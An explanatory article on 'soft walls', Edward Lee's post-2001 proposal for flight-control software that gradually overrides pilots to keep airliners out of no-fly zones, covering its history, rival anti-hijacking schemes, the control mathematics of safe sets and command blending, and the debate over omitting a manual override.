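# Soft walls: flight control that overrides pilots to keep aircraft out of forbidden airspace

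## What soft walls are and why they were proposed

A soft wall is a boundary that an aircraft's own flight-control software enforces at the edge of a no-fly zone, such as the airspace over lower Manhattan or around a nuclear power plant. When a pilot steers towards the zone, the software steers the other way, gently at first and harder as the aircraft gets closer, until the pilot can no longer make the aircraft enter. Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the system in 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September.

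A pilot approaching a soft wall would feel what Lee called "some external force pushing the aircraft away", according to *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism*, a Voice of America feature (Richard, 2003). If the pilot pushed back, Lee said, the force would grow until it overrode the pilot. In *A no-fly zone for terrorism*, published by Salon in the first months after the attacks, he compared the effect to flying into swirling turbulence, with the nose of the aircraft seeming to tip over. A pilot on an ordinary route would notice nothing. The force would build gradually because Lee wanted pilots to keep as much control as they could have without entering the zone.

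### The computer between pilot and aircraft

The proposal depends on fly-by-wire control. In older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Programmers write the rule that turns the pilot's inputs into movements, and they can write one that doesn't follow those inputs exactly.

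Manufacturers had already used that freedom for flight envelope protection. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft neither breaks nor stalls. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. If the pilot of a protected aircraft pulls the nose up too far, the computers either ignore the excess part of the command or make the controls heavier, so that the pilot has to pull harder to continue. Pilot authority is the extent to which the pilot's commands determine what the aircraft does. Airbus and Boeing gave their pilots different amounts of authority. They also differed in how they provided for manual override, in which the pilot switches off or overpowers the computers.

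Some people saw soft walls as an extension of existing flight automation. Peter Huber, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, had argued for years that flying would be safer if humans had less control. He pointed out that fly-by-wire software already overrules a pilot who tries to stall. An airline pilot who spoke to Salon under the name P. Smith objected. He said he could accept an aircraft that prevents a stall, but "not one that takes navigation into its own hands".

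Smith drew the central distinction between envelope protection, which limits how an aircraft flies, and soft walls, which limit where it goes. Nobody on board wants a stall, so software that prevents one does what the pilot wants, as long as it works properly. A no-fly zone protects people on the ground, and the aircraft would fly just as well inside it. The interests of the people on the ground and those on board can conflict, and in the extreme case Lee openly sided with the people on the ground. He argued that no emergency is serious enough to justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that it would be better to lose the aircraft with everyone aboard.

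People also have to decide which streets a zone covers, whereas aerodynamics fixes the speed at which a wing stalls. In his white paper on the scheme, quoted in Salon, Lee called the placing and shape of the zones "partly a political, military, and ethical question". A less famous street than Fifth Avenue might be the best place for a crippled airliner to come down, and its residents would have good reason to lobby for a zone of their own.

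The last difference is that sensors on the aircraft can measure the airflow that warns of a stall, but no sensor can detect a no-fly zone, which exists only as coordinates in a database. The software therefore has to rely on a measurement of the aircraft's position, and any error in that measurement shifts where the wall takes effect.

### What Lee proposed

Each aircraft would carry a map combining a three-dimensional model of the airspace, data about the ground, and the rules on where aircraft may fly. GPS would track the aircraft's position, with the on-board gyroscopes as a backup, and the flight computers would compare that position with the map. Near a forbidden zone, the computers would begin to steer away and would oppose any manoeuvre by the pilot that would take the aircraft across the boundary. They would combine their commands with the pilot's using a formula explained in the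 next section.

Much of the technology for soft walls already existed. Airliners carried ground-proximity warning systems, which track position, speed, altitude and rate of climb and sound an alarm when the aircraft is heading for terrain. Richard described Lee's addition as a layer of software that acts on such a warning instead of only sounding it. Flight International reported that installing soft walls on a modern fly-by-wire aircraft would require only software changes. Most aircraft at the time were not fly-by-wire. Lee thought his team could work through the autopilot on those, though nobody knew how long that would take or what it would cost. He expected certification to cost more than the hardware and the programming.

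The design differed from most of its competitors in two ways. It ran entirely on board, so it needed no radio link, and it had no off switch. "Manual override on the aircraft is certainly out of the question", Lee wrote in the white paper. The reason is that a hijacker in the pilot's seat can reach any switch that the pilot can. Lee thought override from the ground was "perhaps doable", but that an attacker could target either the communications or the authorisation. A later section covers the argument over leaving out an override.

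Lee raised some of the difficulties himself. A passenger with the right radio transmitter could make GPS useless from inside the cabin, so the design would need enough layers of backup that losing the signal did not disable the aircraft. He also imagined an engine fire close to a forbidden zone. To keep the aircraft out, the software might feed more fuel to the engine when any pilot would cut it off. This could happen even if the software had accurate data on the aircraft's position.

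### The other ways to stop a hijacked airliner

Lee's plan was one of many that autumn. In *Remarks to Airline Employees in Chicago, Illinois*, Bush (2001) set aside $500 million for aircraft security and named two uses for it. One was stronger cockpit doors, so that pilots would always be in command. The other was exploring technology that would let air traffic controllers take over an aircraft in distress and land it by remote control, even though this would take command away from the pilots.

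The officials who had to produce recommendations quickly chose to secure cockpit doors. The Rapid Response Team on Aircraft Security's *Meeting the Aircraft Security Challenge* (2001), a report to the US Transportation Secretary dated 1 October, started from the principle that "the crew always retains control of the aircraft". The team wanted a barrier on the cockpit door of every US airliner within 90 days, and a transponder (the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers) that would keep sending a hijack signal even if someone in the cockpit switched it off. This approach leaves pilots' authority intact and seeks only to control who can fly the aircraft. It offers no protection when someone dangerous is already in the cockpit, or when a pilot opens the door to save a hostage.

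If the door failed, the remaining defence was to shoot the aircraft down. The Irish Times' *Security measures for US aircraft unveiled* reported in September 2001 that the president had given two generals a role in such orders. According to the NZ Herald, the White House confirmed that the most senior officers in the chain of command could order the destruction of an airliner that posed an imminent threat to people below, but only as a last resort and if they could not reach the president. The decision then falls to an officer on the ground who has very little time and imperfect knowledge of what is happening on board. Shooting the airliner down kills the passengers even if the officer is right about the threat, and a mistaken order would destroy an airliner that was only lost or damaged. Supporters of soft walls relied on the comparison with shootdowns. Boeing's research arm, Phantom Works,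 told Flight International that crews would be better off with a soft wall than being shot at or having someone on the ground commandeer their aircraft.

Control from the ground had the most prominent backer, the president, and the support of many inventors. John Sampson, technical adviser to a group called the International Aviation Safety Association, promoted a version he called RoboLander. The patent *Anti-hijacking system operable in emergencies to deactivate on-board flight controls* covers a system that cuts off the cockpit and flies the aircraft remotely through its autopilot. A controller with such a link could do much more than a soft wall can, including land the passengers safely. But the controller would need complete, real-time data on the aircraft's condition, and Lee pointed to the delay in sending that data down and commands back. The link also creates a new vulnerability,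 because an attacker could jam it, break into it, or be working at the ground station.

In a forced automatic landing, neither the pilot nor the controller directs the aircraft. In the simplest version, the pilot presses a panic button and an onboard computer flies the aircraft to the nearest airfield and lands it. In 2006 Boeing received a US patent on a more elaborate version, which it called an uninterruptible autopilot. Flight International listed three ways to activate it: a switch for the pilots, sensors on the cockpit door that trip when someone applies more than a set force, and a radio or satellite link from the ground. After that, nobody on board can regain control. According to the Canadian text of the patent, Google Patents' *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, the system cuts off the cockpit controls and draws its power from a separate supply whose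 circuit breakers are out of reach. The flight plan can come from the aircraft's own memory or from the ground.

Boeing's inventors wanted to remove any human decision that threats on board could influence. They argued that cockpit doors and armed guards both fail because a person under threat may decide to give way. An aircraft that nobody on board can command is no use to a hijacker, and the crew cannot give up control however badly the hijackers treat the passengers. But a false alarm is also irrevocable, so a drunken passenger who falls hard against the cockpit door could leave the crew without control for the rest of the flight. The system also has to complete the flight itself, including lowering the landing gear and braking on the runway, and its optional link to the ground has the same weaknesses as any other remote control.

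A soft wall requires little compared with these alternatives, because it takes control only near a boundary and leaves the landing to the pilot. Nobody has to notice a hijacking, since the wall is always active, and for the same reason it works equally well against a hijacker, a suicidal pilot and a lost one. It also does less than the alternatives, because it would not get the passengers back or stop a hijacker from crashing the aircraft in open country or into a building with no zone around it.

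### What became of the idea

A team led by Herman Rediess at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, studied remote control and what it called refuse-to-crash systems, including ones that limit a pilot's ability to fly in certain airspace. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 2002) presents passages from the team's report alongside replies from Sampson. The team conceded that the concepts were "technically feasible" but found little else in their favor. Boeing and Airbus had about 2,304 fly-by-wire aircraft in service worldwide and 8,663 without it, so a system limited to fly-by-wire types would have covered roughly one in five. The team objected that converting the others would be hugely expensive and, for many older aircraft, impractical, and that terrorists would choose or buy an unmodified aircraft.

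Incomplete coverage is a stronger objection to soft walls as a deterrent than as a safety device. If only half the fleet is equipped, a careful terrorist can choose an unequipped aircraft, but a disturbed or disoriented pilot flies whatever aircraft the airline has assigned. The objection also weakens as airlines replace old aircraft. Sampson answered it by proposing to design the automation into the next generation of aircraft and phase it in over decades, as regulators had done with quieter engines. Replacing aircraft does less to address the team's doubt about whether pilots would accept the system. Rediess and his colleagues wrote that pilots understood that Airbus's envelope limits were for their own safety, but might not so easily accept limits on where they could fly.

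Boeing's Phantom Works nevertheless collaborated with the University of California on soft walls and asked the US Department of Defense for more research money. Reports differ on how far the work had got by then. Flight International reported that Boeing wanted to test the algorithms in high-fidelity simulators and eventually in aircraft, but AVweb, a news service for pilots, wrote in July 2003 that Boeing was already helping Lee with simulator tests. Flight International's account fits better with Boeing still seeking funds.

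The avionics maker Honeywell began developing its Auto-Avoid System before the attacks, as a safety system for pilots who react too slowly to a ground-proximity alarm (Jensen, 2003, *Editor's Note*). With restricted airspace added to the terrain database, the same equipment could keep an aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The system followed a simpler rule than Lee's, warning the pilot and, if the pilot did not respond within five seconds, having the autopilot turn the aircraft away. A Honeywell researcher told Warwick that the manoeuvre was less than 0.2 g, about as sharp as a turn with 30 degrees of bank. Honeywell was also working with Phantom Works and NASA on a version for fly-by-wire airliners that could take control from a pilot who meant to crash. It expected to fly this version on NASA's Boeing 757 within two years, but it is unclear whether it ever did.

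Honeywell flew the safety version on a small King Air and an Airbus A319. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the A319 made three runs at a mountain near Monterey, California, with a test pilot who had instructions to ignore the alarms. Selling the system was harder, partly because of certification. Jensen noted that the warning system had to meet only Level C of the standard for airborne software, while a system that could take the controls would have to meet Level A, the most stringent. A Honeywell spokesman therefore suggested first certifying a version with manual override, then a "hardened" version without it. But Airbus and Boeing both insisted that pilots stay in control, and the pilots' union objected to anything its members could not turn off. Honeywell replied that pilots could have passwords to regain control (Pope, 2008, in *Avionics Update*). This would remove most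 of the security benefit, because a hijacker could threaten someone who knew the password, and it would not stop a pilot with bad intentions at all. Trimble reported in *Honeywell talking to Airbus and Boeing about fitting device* that Honeywell had mainly hoped to put the system on the Airbus A350 and the Boeing 787, and that it thought a retrofit of existing fly-by-wire airliners unlikely because of the cost.

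A better-funded European project, SAFEE (Security of Aircraft in the Future European Environment), began in February 2004 with a budget of 35.8 million euros over four years and Airbus among its members, according to AviationPros' *Is a Non-Hijackable Plane Possible?*. One participant thought a product might reach the market around 2010 to 2012. Most of the project dealt with detecting threats in the cabin, but the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's site for research results, also describes an emergency avoidance system to protect against flight into terrain, obstacles or "areas prohibited for security reasons". That description fits a soft wall, but the system would have operated differently, because it acted only when a separate threat-assessment system triggered it, and SAFEE equipment could send commands to the aircraft only with the pilot's authorisation or after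 the cockpit crew had failed an identity check. A genuine pilot who intended murder would pass that check. The researchers wrote a scenario for an attack by an insider but left it out of the simulator trials of the threat-assessment system because it produced none of the warning signs that the system looked for.

SAFEE aimed to write a preliminary specification for the avoidance system and gather pilots' opinions of it. A follow-on project, SOFIA, worked on the other half of SAFEE's flight protection, the automatic return. According to CORDIS's *Flying out of danger on autopilot*, nine organisations from seven countries developed a system that would take over an aircraft in a security emergency and land it at the nearest airport.

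In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf flew it into the French Alps while terrain alarms sounded in the cockpit, killing all 150 people on board. Aviation experts again called for software that could take control from a pilot who ignores such alarms, Gant News reported. Klaus Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, raised the possibility of taking control from the ground, according to *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015). Fourteen years after Lee's proposal, people in the industry were still discussing both ideas as things to be built. There is no public evidence that any airliner has carried a soft wall in service, or that someone secretly fitted Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, as rumours claim.

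Parts of the old schemes have since appeared in other work. Airbus' *Developments in flight safety and operational efficiency* (2023) describes flight tests in which an aircraft planned its own diversion during a simulated crew incapacitation, taking account of terrain, weather and flight zones. That system is meant to help a crew that cannot fly, so it does not have to overrule anyone. Lee's own idea, software that keeps an aircraft out of forbidden airspace even when a conscious pilot is trying to enter it, has been flown in a military jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a pilot turning an F-16 towards a restricted area. The software gradually took over and flew the jet parallel to the boundary, and the pilot regained control on turning away.

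## How the software takes control from the pilot

An aircraft at cruising speed cannot stop or turn on the spot, so the flight-control software has to intervene while the aircraft can still turn away from the no-fly zone. If it waited until the aircraft reached the edge of the zone, it would act several kilometres too late. Most of the mathematics behind a soft wall is used to work out when to intervene.

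### The last point at which a turn still works

In a level turn, the aircraft banks so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. That pull holds it on a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the angle of bank. With 25 degrees of bank, the radius is about 3.7 km at 130 m/s (250 knots) and 11.6 km at 230 m/s (450 knots). The speed enters as a square, so an aircraft that flies less than twice as fast needs more than three times the room.

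An aircraft flying straight at a wall has to turn through 90 degrees before it stops getting closer, and this turn carries it forward by one turn radius. At 130 m/s, the turn therefore has to begin at least 3.7 km from the wall. In practice it has to begin earlier, because an aircraft takes time to roll into a bank. If the roll takes five seconds at a steady rate, the turn runs about two and a half seconds behind the ideal one, which adds 0.3 km. The turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a 20 m/s wind blowing towards the wall adds another 0.9 km, bringing the total close to 5 km.

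Whether an aircraft can avoid the wall depends on its heading as well as its distance. An aircraft approaching the wall at an angle θ needs a distance of R(1 − cos θ) to turn parallel to it. At 130 m/s and 25 degrees of bank, this is 0.5 km for an approach angle of 30 degrees. At the same speed and bank, an aircraft flying alongside the wall 500 m away can easily stay out, but one flying straight at it from 3 km away can no longer avoid it.

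A steeper bank would still save the second aircraft. At 45 degrees the turn radius falls to 1.7 km, but everyone on board feels 1.4 times their normal weight instead of 1.1. The designer has to choose between a harder turn and a wall that takes effect further out, in airspace where the pilot is allowed to fly.

One way to allow for all this is to surround the aircraft with an imaginary region whose size depends on the aircraft's performance and the flight conditions. *Automatic airspace avoidance using advanced flight control system*, a Wichita State University thesis, applies this method to a light single-engine aircraft. As this region begins to overlap the forbidden airspace, control shifts gradually from the pilot to the software. The software's share depends on the size of the overlap and the steepness of the approach. Simulations can only show that the region was large enough in the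 cases tested. Guaranteeing that it always will be requires determining exactly which situations are safe.

### Finding the safe set

Engineers call the list of numbers that describes an aircraft's situation at one instant its state. The model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the study that put such a system on an F-16, uses eight numbers: the roll, pitch and heading angles, two map coordinates, altitude, roll rate, and load factor (the force the occupants feel, in multiples of their weight). The safe set contains every state from which a backup manoeuvre, chosen in advance, would still keep the aircraft within its limits.

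To write this in symbols, let c(x) be the clearance in state x, meaning the distance to the wall, with a negative sign inside the zone. Let x(t) be the state the aircraft reaches by flying the backup manoeuvre for t seconds, starting from x. The safe set is then

S = { x : c(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in B }

The first condition keeps the aircraft out of the zone for T seconds. The second requires the aircraft to finish in B, a smaller set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely by continuing the same manoeuvre. Without B, a manoeuvre that kept the aircraft out of the zone for T seconds but let it enter one second later would satisfy the definition.

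On the F-16, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and B consisted of the states in which the aircraft had completed the turn and was heading away. An airliner banked at 25 degrees would need about 90 seconds for that turn at 130 m/s and nearly 160 seconds at 230 m/s, so the software has to predict the flight at least that far ahead. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) used a continuous circle instead. Its B contains the circles whose centres lie more than one turn radius from the boundary, so the aircraft can keep circling until it runs out of fuel.

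An older method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds a safe set without anyone choosing a backup manoeuvre. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) treats the problem as a game in which a controller acts to keep the aircraft safe and a disturbance, which for a soft wall could be the wind, acts to make it unsafe. The calculation works backwards from the forbidden zone. It adds every state from which the worst disturbance would push the aircraft into the zone within the next moment, despite the controller's best command. It then repeats this step with the enlarged region until the region stops growing. From any state outside the final region, the controller can keep the aircraft out of the forbidden zone whatever the disturbance does. The Hamilton-Jacobi equations describe the boundary of the region as it grows.

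This gives the largest safe set that the model allows, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. The usual method stores a value at every point of a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a model with two map coordinates and a heading needs a million values, which is easy for a computer. The F-16 model, with eight variables, would need 10¹⁶. An engineer could use the smaller model for a wall, but would have to ignore changes in altitude and the time the aircraft takes to roll, or add a margin to cover them.

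Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability*, adapted the method to computers that read the sensors and update their commands at fixed intervals. They divided the states outside the forbidden zone into a region where any command is safe until the next reading, a region where the software must restrict commands, and a region where entry into the zone may be unavoidable. In the ideal theory, the software can wait to act until the aircraft reaches the boundary of the third region. A real computer may take its next reading after the aircraft has crossed that boundary, so it has to start restricting commands slightly earlier. This correction is small for an airliner, which has a turn radius of kilometres and, at 130 m/s, travels only 6.5 m between readings if the computer updates 20 times a second.

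Forward simulation avoids the grid. Many times a second, the software predicts the path the backup manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present state and records the smallest clearance along it. It needs only one predicted path each time, however many zones are on the map. The method is cautious because it counts a state as safe only if that particular manoeuvre works, so it can exclude states from which a different manoeuvre would work. The aircraft 3 km from the wall is outside the safe set if the backup turn uses 25 degrees of bank and inside it if the turn uses 45. The basic simulation also leaves out adverse wind, so it can count a state as safe when it is not.

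### Mixing the two commands

Once the software knows how much room is left, it needs a rule for using that knowledge. Press accounts of Lee's scheme describe what a pilot would feel but give no equation. The one in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* produces much the same behaviour:

u = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

Here u is the command that reaches the flight controls, and "pilot" and "backup" are the commands that the pilot and the backup manoeuvre would give. λ is the software's share of u. It depends on h, the smallest clearance along the simulated backup manoeuvre, including a term for whether the manoeuvre ends in B. The designer picks β, which sets how early the software begins to interfere. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but as h falls to zero, λ rises to exactly 1 and the pilot's command no longer has any effect.

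The F-16 team converted distance from the boundary into a measure of time to collision. As an example, with numbers that are not theirs, suppose h is the seconds left before the backup turn becomes impossible and β is 0.1. An airliner flies straight at a wall at 130 m/s in no wind, and its backup turn is to the right at 25 degrees of bank. The pilot pushes the stick left to keep the wings level against a full command to roll right.

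| Seconds left (h) | Distance from the wall | Software's share (λ) | Left stick needed to fly straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 km | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 6.3 km | 0.14 | 16% |
| 10 | 5.0 km | 0.37 | 58% |
| 6.9 | 4.6 km | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.1 km | 0.74 | impossible |
| 0 | 3.7 km | 1.00 | impossible |

At λ = 0.5, equal and opposite full commands cancel, so a pilot holding the stick hard left can only just keep the aircraft straight. A moment later the aircraft rolls right whatever the pilot does. This fits SpaceDaily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay*, which describes the avionics in Lee's scheme countering a pilot's bank to the left by banking right. The software overpowers the pilot 0.9 km before the last possible turning point. Doubling β would halve that distance and make the takeover twice as sudden.

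Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, took speed into account for a related reason. When they first measured clearance in metres, no single value of β suited both fast and slow flight. A value that braked a fast drone smoothly was too restrictive for a slow one near the boundary. They fixed this by dividing the clearance by the drone's speed towards the wall.

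Blending keeps an aircraft that starts in the safe set inside it, even if the pilot steers towards the wall the whole time. The margin h changes continuously, so the aircraft would have to pass through h = 0 to leave. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the controls receive only the backup command. By the definition of the safe set, the backup manoeuvre flown from there keeps the aircraft inside.

Singletary and colleagues proved the result for any continuous rule that gives the backup manoeuvre full control when h is zero, not just the exponential curve. Designers can therefore adjust how resistance builds up to suit pilots without losing the guarantee. If the pilot's command and the backup command are both within the limits on roll rate and load factor, any weighted average of them is too, so the aircraft can carry out the mixed command.

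The backup manoeuvre must lead away from the wall. A drone that stopped and hovered exactly at the boundary would be stuck there, because the pilot's share of control would be zero and no command to leave would get through. Singletary and colleagues therefore had their backup move the drone a short distance back before hovering. An airliner whose backup turn ended parallel to the wall could similarly get stuck flying along the boundary under software control. The 180-degree turn avoids this because the margin grows as the aircraft heads away, which returns control to the pilot.

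### Switching and least-change control

A simpler design leaves the pilot in full control until the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the backup manoeuvre. Honeywell's system worked roughly like this, with a warning and a five-second wait. Switching interferes with the pilot as late as possible and gives certification engineers only two modes to examine. But the takeover is abrupt, and it can recur if the software returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the safe set. A determined pilot could then keep turning towards the wall, and the software would turn the aircraft away each time with a full reversal of the controls. Making the software finish its turn before returning control would prevent this, but at 130 m/s it would lock the pilot out for about a minute and a half.

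Least-change optimisation is more selective. The software looks for the command closest to the pilot's that still satisfies a safety condition, and if the pilot's own command satisfies it, the software changes nothing. The usual condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

If the software can set a drone's velocity directly and α is 0.1 per second, the drone may approach the wall at up to 100 m/s from 1,000 m away and up to 10 m/s from 100 m away. At the wall, it may not approach at all. Engineers call h a control barrier function if at least one permissible command satisfies the condition in every state, a requirement that can be hard to meet.

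Plain distance fails that test for an airliner. One that is 1,000 m from the wall and closing at 130 m/s already exceeds the 100 m/s limit, and no roll command can slow its approach to that speed at once. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that, in general, an arbitrary safety function may leave the software with no acceptable command when controls are limited. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter of this kind that kept simulated aircraft away from both boundaries and other aircraft, but it leaves the formal treatment of control limits to future work and names the backup method as a way to do it. If h comes from a simulated backup manoeuvre, the backup command is always acceptable inside the safe set.

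The combination takes a lot of computing. To judge a small change in the present command, the software must calculate how that change would shift every later point on the backup path. For the eight-variable aircraft model, it must solve 72 differential equations at each step, then an optimisation problem with many constraints. Blending requires only the eight equations that predict the path. Van Wijk and colleagues noted that certification rules might exclude software that solves a large optimisation problem in flight. This is a serious concern because Honeywell found that the system would have to meet the strictest software standard.

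As a compromise, they proposed software that still mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, but calculates the smallest share for the backup that satisfies the safety conditions. Ordinary blending takes that share from a hand-tuned curve. They derived a formula for the share, so the software doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in flight, and the number of equations falls to 24. However, the software can still choose only among mixtures of the two commands, while full optimisation can pick any command the aircraft can carry out.

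The team compared all three methods in a simulation of an aircraft flying at 200 m/s, with a backup turn at 45 degrees of bank and a destination placed far behind the boundary. All three kept the aircraft out. It flew smoothly along the boundary under the two optimised methods, but under ordinary blending it rocked from side to side as the software's share of control swung between zero and one. A simpler test, with a vehicle moving along a line, suggests why. Near the point of balance, the push depends almost entirely on the vehicle's distance from the boundary and very little on its speed, so the vehicle bounces like a weight on a spring with hardly any damping.

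Singletary and colleagues had found the opposite three years earlier. They simulated an inverted pendulum, and when they adjusted the controllers to let it approach its limit quickly, the optimised version oscillated and the blended one did not. They attributed this to numerical instability in the optimisation. Aaron Ames of Caltech is an author of both papers. The backup commands probably account for much of the difference between the results. The pendulum's backup command depended on its speed as well as its angle, which damps the motion, while the backup for the vehicle on a line always braked at full strength. If the backup commands are the cause, an engineer could reduce the oscillation by designing a better backup manoeuvre, without giving up blending.

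Blending has another drawback that tuning β won't remove, which is that it applies the same share to every part of the command. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the pilot pulls up at 2 g to avoid another aircraft while the backup manoeuvre calls for a level turn at 1.1 g. The flight controls receive 1.55 g, even though the climb may not have brought the aircraft closer to the wall. Least-change optimisation could leave the climb unchanged and alter only the roll. Van Wijk and colleagues considered giving each part of the command its own share, but found no simple formula for doing so.

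Even so, blending can warn a pilot who has strayed towards a zone by mistake, because it starts to resist while the pilot's command is still harmless. The pilot can feel that resistance and turn away. A filter optimised to intervene as little as possible gives less warning, though designers could make it act earlier by lowering α, or add a separate alarm.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies only to an aircraft that starts inside the safe set. An aircraft might start outside the set if it takes off from an airfield close to a zone, or if the authorities activate a new zone during its flight. At 230 m/s, a zone that appears 10 km ahead is too close to avoid with a turn at 25 degrees of bank. The formula still gives a command in that case. It treats a negative margin as zero, so λ equals 1 and the software flies the backup turn with full control, but the aircraft may still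 enter the zone.

The model of the aircraft also has to be good enough. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* treats the F-16 as a point with no sideslip, uses simple delays for its response to commands, and ignores wind. The paper acknowledges that its safety guarantee depends on this model, and cites earlier work on robots in which simplified models still gave practical assurances for the full machine. For an airliner near a city, ignoring the wind is the boldest of these simplifications. The 0.9 km of drift in the earlier example is about a quarter of the turn radius. The drift is worse if the aircraft keeps circling, because a steady wind of 20 m/s moves the circle 3.6 km on each lap at 130 m/s and eventually carries it over the wall. The software would have to measure the wind and correct for it, or keep an extra margin for the strongest wind it might meet.

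Speed is another part of the model that can change during the turn. The F-16 software commanded roll rate and load factor but not airspeed, so a hostile pilot could accelerate during the turn. Going from 130 to 150 m/s widens the turn from 3.7 to 4.9 km, so a turn that was just possible when the software began it might no longer be. The controller in the Wichita State thesis set airspeed as well as bank angle, which deals with the problem but takes more away from the pilot. The alternative is to calculate the margin for the highest speed the aircraft could reach.

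The backup method normally assumes that the software knows the aircraft's exact state, including its position and heading, which no real sensor can provide. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path. If the whole envelope stays clear of the zone, so does the aircraft. The envelope has to allow for errors that grow during the manoeuvre, partly because the software keeps steering by its mistaken estimate. A heading error of one degree, for example, moves the aircraft about 175 m sideways over 10 km. The guarantee holds as long as the measurement errors stay within a known limit. Deliberately false position data can exceed any limit the designers chose, a problem covered in a later section.

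Finally, the aircraft has to be able to fly the backup manoeuvre. With a failed engine or ice on its wings, it may not manage the planned bank without losing height. The proof also requires the backup command to change smoothly as the aircraft's state changes. The F-16 system turned in whichever direction was shorter, but when an aircraft is heading straight at a wall, a tiny change of heading can switch the shorter turn from left to right. A pilot who weaved at that point could make the backup command jump back and forth unless the software kept to one direction.

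### When zones lie close together

A single straight wall always leaves open space on one side, but several walls together may not, even if each would be easy to avoid on its own.

Three forbidden zones might form a U, open to the south, with an aircraft flying north into it at 130 m/s. The aircraft can avoid either side wall by turning away from it, and the northern wall by turning either way. To get out, it has to turn around, and a level half-turn at 25 degrees of bank is two radii, or 7.4 km, across. If the U is narrower than that, the turn doesn't fit. At 230 m/s the half-turn is 23 km across.

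Three separate soft walls would handle a U-shaped boundary badly. The pushes from the western and eastern walls would cancel while the aircraft flew on north, and the northern wall would then turn it into one of them. The software therefore has to consider the zones together. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* does this by taking the smallest clearance from any limit and testing a single backup manoeuvre against all of them. Nowhere deep inside a narrow U is then safe, so the software turns the aircraft away before it goes in.

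This keeps the aircraft out of all three zones, but it also closes the space between them, which nobody marked as forbidden. How much it closes depends on the aircraft's speed. At 75 m/s, a typical speed for an airliner on its final approach, the half-turn needs only 2.5 km, so an airport in such a pocket might be open to slow aircraft and closed to fast ones. A fixed backup manoeuvre also closes more space than necessary. An aircraft flying up the middle of the U at 130 m/s has room for a half-turn only if the U is 14.8 km wide, but a pilot who first moved over to one side would need only half that width.

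Reachability calculations can also rule out passages that are open. Mitchell and colleagues constructed an example in which a vehicle moves at a fixed speed towards a narrow gap between two triangular forbidden areas and, once a second, chooses to drift left or right. It can get through from many starting points, because the true unsafe regions around the triangles are separate diamonds with room to pass between them. But the unsafe regions that their method calculates grow until they touch, and eventually cover almost everything in front of the gap. The error is on the cautious side, so a vehicle that follows the calculation never hits a triangle, but a pilot would meet resistance in airspace that was legal and safe.

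The hardest case arises when a zone becomes active while an aircraft is already inside the pocket. No turn then avoids every wall, but the blending formula still gives the software full control, and it would fly the backup turn through whichever zone lay in the way. The smallest-clearance rule treats a metre inside one zone the same as a metre inside any other, so the software could choose the least harmful crossing only if the authorities ranked the zones in advance and the designers added that ranking to the software.

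## The argument over who should have the last word

Lee's case for a wall that nobody on board can switch off rests on four claims. Some people who get hold of an airliner's controls will want to kill. They will be able to use any off switch. No emergency on board is serious enough to justify endangering a crowded city. And a soft wall restricts the pilot only slightly, because it leaves the pilot free to do anything else. If all four claims are true, an off switch mainly helps attackers, but some are much weaker than others.

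### A switch that only honest pilots can use

The claim about malice was new to aviation in 2001. Until then, according to the FAA's *Transponder Continuous Operation* (2003), a crew would have given in to a hijacker's demands, flown where he wanted and left the authorities to resolve the situation. Nobody had planned for a hijacker who could fly. Lee told Salon that a fully fuelled Boeing 777 was "probably the most dangerous weapon that civilians are ever entrusted with". Few people would now deny that a hijacker who can fly may reach the controls. How often this will happen is much less certain, and the value of a wall depends heavily on it.

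The claim about switches holds for any control that one person in the cockpit can work alone. Texas Instruments tried to get round the problem with a circuit breaker that nobody could easily open by hand, so that a hijacker couldn't cut the power to a transponder. Pilots worried that they would be unable to stop a false alarm, so the company developed a way for them to open the breaker when something went wrong. Robert Correa of Texas Instruments announced this in a letter to Flight International but would not reveal the details. Secrecy might stop a hijacker from the cabin, but every pilot who might need the release has to know how it works, so secrecy can't stop a pilot from misusing it.

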